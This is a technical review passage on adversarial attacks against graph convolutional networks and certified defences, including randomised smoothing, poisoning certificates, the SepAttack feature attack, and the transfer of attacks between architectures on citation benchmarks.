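A cruder bound needs no relaxation. Multiplying by Â never enlarges the overall difference between two feature matrices, because no eigenvalue of Â exceeds 1 in size, and the ReLU never enlarges it either. If s₀ and s₁ are the largest singular values of the two weight matrices, then the scores before the softmax satisfy

‖Z(X′) − Z(X)‖ ≤ s₀s₁‖X′ − X‖.

Changing 12 words moves X by √12, or about 3.5. If both singular values are 1, no margin can change by more than √2 × 3.5 = 4.9, so a node with a larger margin keeps its predicted class.

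Abbahaddou (2025), in *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning*, links a network's expected robustness to how close its weight matrices are to orthonormal (all singular values equal to 1). The resulting GCN, called GCORN, keeps its weight matrices close to orthonormal during training to resist attacks on node features. Because the theory concerns expected robustness, it does not certify individual nodes.

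Small weights alone do not make a model robust. Dividing W₁ by ten makes the bound ten times smaller, but it also shrinks every margin by the same factor, so the same attacks succeed. The constraint helps only if training can still separate the classes by a wide margin.

### When the edges vary

The linear programme for word changes requires Â to be constant. The first layer then computes ÂXW₀, which is linear in X, and the second multiplies the hidden values by known numbers. If the attacker changes edges, Â is unknown, so the second layer multiplies unknown entries of Â by hidden values that also depend on Â. Relaxing the ReLU does not remove these products. The entries are also nonlinear functions of the edges, since each contains the square roots of two degrees. As the three-node path showed, a single new edge can change every entry. More nodes also become relevant, because any paper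 in the graph could become a neighbour of the target.

*Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations* (2019), by Bojchevski and Günnemann, gave the first certificate for edge changes. The certificate does not apply to the GCN, because it covers only models whose predictions are linear in personalised PageRank, a measure of how often a random walk that keeps returning to one node visits each of the others. In 2020, Zügner and Günnemann published a certificate for edge changes that does apply to the GCN, but its guarantees are looser without a limit on the number of changes at each node.

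### A vote over random graphs

Randomised smoothing runs the classifier on many copies of the graph, each with random changes, and returns the most common label. If that label wins by a large enough majority, a few deliberate changes cannot alter the result, because the randomness often undoes or hides them. The proof uses only the label's share of the vote and requires no analysis of Â, so it works for any classifier.

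Suppose the random changes keep each entry of the adjacency matrix with probability 0.9 and flip it with probability 0.1, and the attacker flips one entry. The clean and attacked graphs differ only in that entry, so only its value after the random changes matters:

| Entry after the random changes | Probability, starting from the clean graph | Probability, starting from the attacked graph |
|---|---|---|
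| Same as in the clean graph | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Opposite | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Let the top label have probability 0.95 on copies of the clean graph. In the worst case, the classifier gives this label on all copies in the first row, which become rare after the attack. They account for 0.9 of the 0.95 but for only 0.1 afterwards. The remaining 0.05 must come from the second row, where every outcome becomes nine times as likely. The label therefore keeps a probability of at least

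0.1 + 9 × 0.05 = 0.55.

It still has a majority, so the program can certify it. With a starting probability of 0.94, the guaranteed probability is only 0.1 + 9 × 0.04 = 0.46, so the certificate fails. Certification requires a starting probability above about 0.944 for one flip and 0.994 for two.

A label can still win without a majority if the other votes are split. If no other label had a probability above 0.02 in the second case, none could exceed 9 × 0.02 = 0.18 after the attack, and the label with 0.46 would still win. Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, used this refinement and found that it usually gives better certificates.

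The guarantee applies to the vote, not to the original GCN, whose single prediction may still be fragile. It is also statistical, because a program can only estimate the probabilities from samples. Bojchevski and colleagues drew a million samples and used a lower confidence limit, so each certificate holds with 99% confidence. Certifying every test node of Cora-ML took less than 25 minutes.

### Random changes that spare the graph

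Flipping all entries with the same probability adds too many random edges to a sparse graph. Cora-ML has so many unconnected pairs of papers that even a probability of 0.01 adds about 28 random edges per paper, compared with an average of six real ones. Bojchevski and colleagues therefore chose separate probabilities for deleting an existing edge and adding a new one. In one test, they deleted edges with probability 0.4 and added them with probability 0.00002, so fewer than one paper in ten gained an edge.

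By the same arithmetic, a label then needs a probability above 0.8 to survive one adversarial deletion, but above 0.99998 to survive one addition. The random changes almost never add an edge, so they do little to mask one that an attacker adds. Raising the deletion probability to 0.6 and the addition probability to 0.01 lowers the requirement for one addition to about 0.83, but brings back the 28 random edges. Bojchevski and colleagues accordingly found that additions, which are the changes attackers mostly make, were the hardest to certify.

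Separate probabilities for deleting and adding also improve the certificates for words, though less than for edges. When every word had a 0.1 probability of being added or deleted, the average certified budget for a GCN on Cora-ML was two words. With a probability of 0.6 for deleting a word and 0.01 for adding one, the average budget was ten deletions or 3.4 additions.

Deletion certificates also apply when an attacker has already added edges to the graph that the defender sees. Deleting those edges would restore the clean graph, so a certificate that covers at least that many deletions proves that the attack has not changed the label.

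### Certified budgets and attack budgets

Wang, Jia and colleagues (2020) proved in *Certified Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Structural Perturbation* that, for noise that treats all entries alike, no larger budget can be certified without using more information about the classifier. Certified accuracy is the share of test nodes whose predicted label is both correct and provably stable. On Cora, their smoothed GCN had a certified accuracy of 55% for five edge changes at the target node, 50% for ten and 49% for 15.

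The guarantee has little practical value, although these budgets are larger than those of most targeted attacks. The test kept each entry in the target's row of the adjacency matrix with probability 0.7 and flipped it otherwise, which gives the target about 800 random neighbours on Cora. Classifiers that use only the words scored 58% to 60% on Cora in earlier studies with the same number of labels per class, and no edge change can affect them. Wang and colleagues point out that at a probability of 0.5 the graph carries no information, and certified accuracy no longer depends on the budget.

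Gosch and colleagues used separate probabilities on Citeseer, 0.6 for deletion and 0.01 for addition. The table gives the certified accuracy in percent.

| Model | No attack | 3 additions | 5 deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 38.3 | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| GCN, adversarial training | 35.3 | 12.4 | 17.9 |
| Soft-Median-GDC | 63.5 | 62.0 | 62.3 |
| GPRGNN | 56.2 | 44.1 | 46.1 |
| GPRGNN, adversarial training | 72.3 | 69.1 | 69.8 |

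The smoothed GCN is much less accurate than an ordinary one even before any attack, and it has almost no guarantees against three added edges. Adversarially trained GPRGNN keeps nearly all of its accuracy. But the smoothing noise gives each paper 20 or more random edges and deletes most of its real ones, so a model that does well under it must rely mainly on the papers' words.

For the GCN, there is a wide gap between the robustness that can be proved and the damage that attacks have shown. With three changes per target, Nettack made a retrained GCN mislabel 59% of the targets on Cora, so at least that share could not have been certified as robust. On Citeseer, smoothing certifies a correct label for only 2% of nodes against three additions. The datasets and settings differ, and it is unknown whether nodes that were neither successfully attacked nor certified are robust. Certificates are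 even further from covering whole-graph attacks, since changing 5% of the edges in Citeseer means nearly 200 changes. They are strongest for word changes, which usually do less damage than edge changes.

### Proofs against poisoning

The certificates above assume that the weights are fixed before the attack. Wang, Pang and Dong extended smoothing to poisoning by treating training and prediction as a single function of the graph. Their program trains a new GCN on each random copy and takes a vote among the trained models. The earlier proof then applies unchanged, but every random copy requires a full training run.

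Wang, Pang and Dong used only 20 models, kept each entry's value with probability 0.999, and set the confidence level at 90%. Twenty models are too few for a proof, because even if all of them agreed, the lower confidence limit on the vote would be 0.89, and certifying one flip at this noise level takes more than 0.9995. They wanted the certified budgets mainly to show attackers which nodes are easiest to mislabel.

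Two later certificates avoid repeated training by using the neural tangent kernel, which describes the training of very wide networks. With this kernel, the outcome of training is the solution of a much simpler problem, whose conditions can be written together with the attacker's choices as one mixed-integer linear programme. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) certifies predictions against poisoned node features. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2025) certifies them against flipped training labels.

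Both proofs hold for sufficiently wide networks, and the standard GCN, with 16 hidden values, is not wide enough. Neither proof covers added or deleted edges, so neither guarantees robustness against Metattack.

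## Why attacks and defences settled on this model

Researchers who study attacks often use the GCN as both surrogate and victim. They have good mathematical reasons to use it as a surrogate, but they use it as a victim more because of precedent, since any model that can be trained and tested could fill that role.

### How common the choice is

The survey *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data* (2018, later extended to newer work) lists the model each attack targets. Of eight attacks on node classification from 2019 and 2020 in its table, five target only the GCN, and the other three target it alongside models such as DeepWalk or GAT. Attacks on fraud detection and on link prediction in changing networks target other models, so the GCN is not the dominant target for every graph task.

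Most tests of defences also rely on the GCN, though readers may not notice. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that studies often use transferred attacks without saying so. The changes to the graph usually come from Nettack or Metattack, both of which use a linearised GCN. When the designers of a defence mention only PGD, they have almost certainly attacked a GCN and then tested the defence on the resulting graph. The Graph Robustness Benchmark, a shared set of tests for new methods, covers only transferred attacks.

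The newer benchmark by Ngo and colleagues has four undefended victim models, but its only surrogates are a GCN and SGC, and each attack uses the same surrogate for every victim. Part of its code comes from DeepRobust, a library of attacks and defences. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020), a review by the library's developers, introduces the GCN in its section on vulnerable models as one of the most successful graph neural networks.

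Wang, Pang and Dong explain that they test mainly the GCN because the attacks they build on "only evaluate GCN". This is a slight exaggeration, since Zügner and Günnemann also tested Metattack on Column Networks and DeepWalk, but it shows how researchers adopt the model used in earlier studies.

The GCN also appears in studies with other aims. *Revisiting Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks for Graph Classification* (2022) uses it as the surrogate for attacks on whole-graph classification. In *GraphIP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for model stealing, an attacker trains a GCN to imitate a victim. On Pubmed, the copy matched the labels of a GCN victim on 94.9% of nodes, compared with 92.1% for a GAT and 88.9% for GraphSAGE. A shared architecture seems to make copying easier, although on another dataset, Computers, the results varied too much between runs to rank the victims. A backdoor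 attack plants a pattern in the training data that later triggers a wrong label. The only one among the survey's 2020 entries, however, targets GIN instead of the GCN, and inserts small subgraphs into whole graphs.

### What the formula makes possible

The linearised GCN computes Â²XW, and Â² does not depend on the features or the weights, so Nettack can calculate the exact effect of a word or edge change on its surrogate without running the network again. A GAT does not allow this shortcut because it computes the weight of each neighbour from the features, so changing one word alters both the features and how the network mixes them.

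Using two layers also limits the search, because a change can affect only nodes within two steps. But this is true of any two-layer network that passes data along edges, and the limit helps less on a dense graph such as PolBlogs, where two steps probably reach most of the nodes.

Attacks such as PGD need the gradient of the output with respect to the edges. The GCN suits them because an edge of weight 0.3 is simply a smaller entry in the adjacency matrix. In a GAT, an edge normally determines only which neighbours are included in the attention calculation, so an attacker first has to decide what a fraction of an edge means. This makes gradient attacks on GATs less convenient but still possible, as Gosch and colleagues showed.

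These properties favour a family of models, not the GCN in particular. SGC has all of them, and its formula is exact without anything being removed. The GCN was even the harder choice for proofs about edge changes, because the first certificate for such changes covered models based on PageRank and did not apply to the GCN. Zügner and Günnemann note that their certificate for word changes works for any network of the same general form. They chose the "well-established GCN" because it had outperformed many models that were more complicated.

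### Cost and precedent

Metattack retrains its surrogate after every change, so training has to be fast. Ngo and colleagues found that preparing a surrogate took 0.7 to 1.6 seconds on Cora, depending on the attack, and no more than 13 seconds on ogbn-arxiv. The benchmark's roughly 453,000 training runs would take five days on a single processor at one second each. RUNG, a recent defended network, takes 131 seconds per run on Cora, and at that speed the same runs would take nearly two years. Speed alone does not explain the choice of the GCN either, because other small networks such as GraphSAGE probably train almost as fast.

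Almost half of the re-tested defences also did worse under global attack than the undefended GCN. This is a good reason to keep the GCN in comparisons, especially as a retuned GCN is still competitive in accuracy. It cannot explain why researchers originally chose the model, because the re-test came four years after Nettack.

Researchers most likely chose the GCN over similar models because earlier studies had used it. A new attack has to be compared with older ones, and this is easiest with the same model, data and splits. In 2026, researchers who derived a new attack from the eigenvectors of Â still tested it on a two-layer GCN with 16 hidden values and the proportions of labelled nodes from the Nettack study. *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) adds GAT and APPNP, a network that makes a prediction at each node and then spreads the predictions by personalised PageRank. But it keeps Cora, Citeseer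 and Pubmed, and it uses only a GCN to study how test set size affects an attack. Ngo and colleagues write that they know of no other area of machine learning where most results rely on so few datasets.

### The strongest feature change

Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, use the simplicity of the linearised GCN to solve an attack problem with a formula. They look for the change ΔX to the features that moves the scores most. Without the ReLU, the scores of a two-layer GCN change by Â²ΔXW. Adding or removing a word changes an entry of X by exactly 1, which makes an exact search impractical, so they relax the budget and allow fractional changes whose squares add up to at most γ. One solution is

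ΔX = √γ v wᵀ.

The unit vector v sets the size of the change at each node in proportion to √(d_i + 1), where d_i is the node's degree. The unit vector w is the combination of features to which W responds most strongly. Mafi and colleagues call this a separation principle because v depends only on the graph and w only on the weights.

On a connected graph, v is the leading eigenvector of Â, the component that remains after over-smoothing. Any other pattern of changes weakens before it reaches the output. v does not depend on the network's depth.

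On the three-node path, the best change has sizes in the ratio √2 : √3 : √2 and keeps its full strength, measured by the square root of its summed squares, through two multiplications. Putting the same budget into node 1 alone preserves only 56% of that strength. An equal change at all three nodes preserves 99.5%, so the exact ratio hardly matters here. It matters more in the graph with 99 nodes around a hub, where an equal change preserves 88%. The best change there is about seven times as large at the hub as at any other node, which uses a third of the budget on the hub.

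Mafi and colleagues' formula shows where a feature change has the most influence on the whole graph, but it doesn't show which nodes are easiest to mislabel. Their description of degree as the fundamental graph quantity that governs vulnerability to feature changes is therefore misleading. When Ngo and colleagues ran feature attacks on single targets, the attacks succeeded on 95% of low-degree nodes and only 12% of high-degree nodes.

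Mafi and colleagues also state that the relaxed problem gives an upper bound on how far the scores of a real GCN can move. This is not generally true. For example, a network with two hidden values can compute ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|, which changes with x, while its linearised version computes x − x = 0 for every x. For a GCN with a ReLU, the formula is therefore a heuristic that needs testing.

#### SepAttack in experiments

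The resulting attack, SepAttack, needs no gradients. With γ = 100, spread over all nodes, it lowered a GCN's accuracy from 85.5% to 28.1% on Cora-ML and from 82.6% to 65.4% on Cora. A version of PGD that changes features takes much more computation but did more damage on both graphs, lowering accuracy by 76.2 points on Cora-ML and 23.0 on Cora, compared with 57.4 and 17.2 for SepAttack.

To check that both parts of the formula matter, Mafi and colleagues replaced v with random values, and the damage on Cora-ML fell from 57.4 points to 11.2. But random values have mixed signs, so changes at neighbouring nodes partly cancel when Â combines them. A fairer baseline keeps w and makes equal changes at every node, and allocating by √(d_i + 1) added only 3 to 10 points to the damage from that baseline across the datasets.

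For a single target, the same reasoning applies with the target's row of Â² in place of v and the difference between two classes' weights in place of w. With five word changes at the target itself, SepAttack caused 23.0% of the targets on Cora to be misclassified, compared with 19.5% for Nettack, and took 5 milliseconds per target, compared with 352 for Nettack. Both methods rank words by the same linear score in this setting, so SepAttack's lead may come from using the victim's own weights, which Nettack does not have access to, and from Nettack's limit on unlikely words.

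Mafi and colleagues also trained GCNs to keep their outputs stable under the formula's change. On Cora, this raised accuracy under SepAttack from 16.0% to 41.3% and lowered accuracy on clean data by half a point. On Pubmed, accuracy under attack rose by only two points. They tested these models only against SepAttack, so the gains may not extend to other attacks. The absolute figures also depend heavily on the set-up, since an undefended GCN had 65.4% accuracy on Cora under the same budget in the earlier experiment, which used a different split.

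#### Transfer to other architectures

Because v does not depend on the model, a change designed for a GCN should also harm any other network that responds to the same combination of features. Mafi and colleagues tested this on GAT, GraphSAGE, APPNP and JKNet. On Cora-ML and Pubmed, which have continuous features in this study, these networks lost 97% to 104% as much accuracy as the GCN did. However, PGD and a single-step gradient attack transferred about equally well, so this result is weak evidence for the separation principle.

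Transfer was much weaker on Cora and Citeseer, which have binary features. The table gives the GCN's loss of accuracy in percentage points, then the loss for each of the other networks as a percentage of the GCN's loss.

| Dataset and attack | GCN's loss | GAT | GraphSAGE | APPNP | JKNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, SepAttack | 17.2 | 50 | 27 | 52 | 73 |
| Cora, PGD | 23.0 | 79 | 75 | 76 | 92 |
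| Citeseer, SepAttack | 12.5 | 22 | 31 | 20 | 43 |
| Citeseer, PGD | 24.1 | 66 | 77 | 64 | 88 |

Mafi and colleagues infer from the transfer rates that different architectures share the direction w when features are continuous but not when they are binary. They do not compare the directions themselves.

### Whether findings carry over

Transfer is just as uneven for edge changes. *Graph Universal Adversarial Attacks* (2020) looks for a few anchor nodes that can change almost any target's label when the attacker flips the target's connections to them. Anchors found on a GCN worked about as well on GAT, DeepWalk and node2vec, and sometimes better. Since DeepWalk and node2vec do not use Â, this attack, like Nettack, probably damages the information in the edges themselves.

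Other attacks depend more on the architecture. In *Surrogate Representation Learning with Isometric Mapping for Gray-box Graph Adversarial Attacks* (2021), every attack built on a GCN did much worse when the victim was ChebNet, the network of Chebyshev filters that Kipf and Welling simplified to obtain the GCN. Attacks can therefore transfer poorly even between closely related models. In the 2026 benchmark, PR-BCD's advantage against its surrogate, the GCN, largely disappeared against GIN, GraphSAGE and PNA.

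Wang, Pang and Dong had more success moving their attacks from a GCN to SGC on Cora. The four attacks left SGC with 66% to 76% accuracy, compared with 63% to 73% for the GCN. The researchers describe this as promising, but transfer to SGC is an easy test because SGC is a GCN without the ReLU.

*Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (2024) tested whether attacks designed on one model also fool others. Changes designed on a GAT transferred well, but those designed on most other networks, including the GCN, generally transferred poorly. The GCN was easy to fool with changes designed on other models, while GAT and APPNP were the most resistant. A study that uses only a GCN as the victim may therefore overstate the danger of transferred attacks.

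But a model that resists an attack designed for another model may still be vulnerable to one designed for it. Gosch and colleagues attacked each model using knowledge of that model and got a different result for GAT. The table gives accuracy on Cora-ML in percent, with ordinary training and an attack budget of 25%.

| Model | Clean | LR-BCD | PR-BCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 79.9 | 47.9 | 44.1 |
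| GAT | 77.2 | 36.2 | 43.5 |
| APPNP | 81.5 | 55.1 | 47.2 |

GAT was far less accurate than the GCN under LR-BCD and about equally accurate under PR-BCD. APPNP was more accurate than the GCN under both. Results for a GCN can therefore overstate or understate the vulnerability of other networks, depending on the network and on what the attacker knows.

General lessons about designing attacks may carry over to other models better than the attacks themselves. Geisler and colleagues repeated their comparison of attack losses on several other models and reached the same conclusions, with few exceptions. Some of these models, such as Jaccard-GCN and RGCN, are modified GCNs, so the check covers a narrower range of models than it might appear to.

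### What the standard tests leave out

Nettack's failure on Squirrel and Chameleon is part of a wider change in how attacks rank on graphs with low homophily. Among the seven attacks that Ngo and colleagues compared, Nettack's average rank against undefended models fell from 1.64 on the citation networks to 5.48 on these two graphs, while the simple baseline rose from 6.27 to 2.33. Defences can also look better than they are on such graphs. On Chameleon, no attack caused an error against GNNGuard, but only because GNNGuard had deleted every edge and the network no longer used the graph.

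Mafi and colleagues tested SepAttack on Texas, Wisconsin and Cornell, three small networks of web pages with low homophily. On average, it caused more errors than PGD on all three, with an error rate of 73.7% against 65.9% on Wisconsin. The victim was again a GCN, which mislabelled 38% to 60% of the pages before any attack, so these tests provide little evidence about models that suit such graphs. Mafi and colleagues also report a largest eigenvalue of 2.2 to 2.3 for the normalised adjacency matrix of these graphs, although their proof shows that it must be 1. The experiment may therefore have used a different matrix from the one in the theorem.

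A second gap is testing on large graphs. On ogbn-arxiv, which is small by industry standards, Ngo and colleagues could fully test only three of their seven attacks and only two undefended models, the GCN and GraphSAGE. Most defences scale poorly too, which is why Mujkanovic and colleagues ran most of their tests on two small citation graphs.

The models that companies use may also differ from those in these studies. Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, surveys twelve fields and concludes that the architectures at the top of public leaderboards are seldom deployed. This judgement is qualitative, but it also applies to attack research, because an attack on a benchmark model may not threaten the system a bank runs. Graph transformers are also largely an open question, which Mafi and colleagues leave to future work.

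Most standard attacks assume an attacker who can add or delete edges between existing nodes and who knows the graph and the training labels. On a social network, it may be easier to create new accounts than to change other people's connections. Researchers have therefore developed attacks that inject new nodes, but a 2020 example in the survey's table again targets only the GCN. One attack in the same table is closer to practice. It adds and deletes edges to evade fraud detectors on Yelp review data, and is judged by its practical effect instead of classification accuracy.
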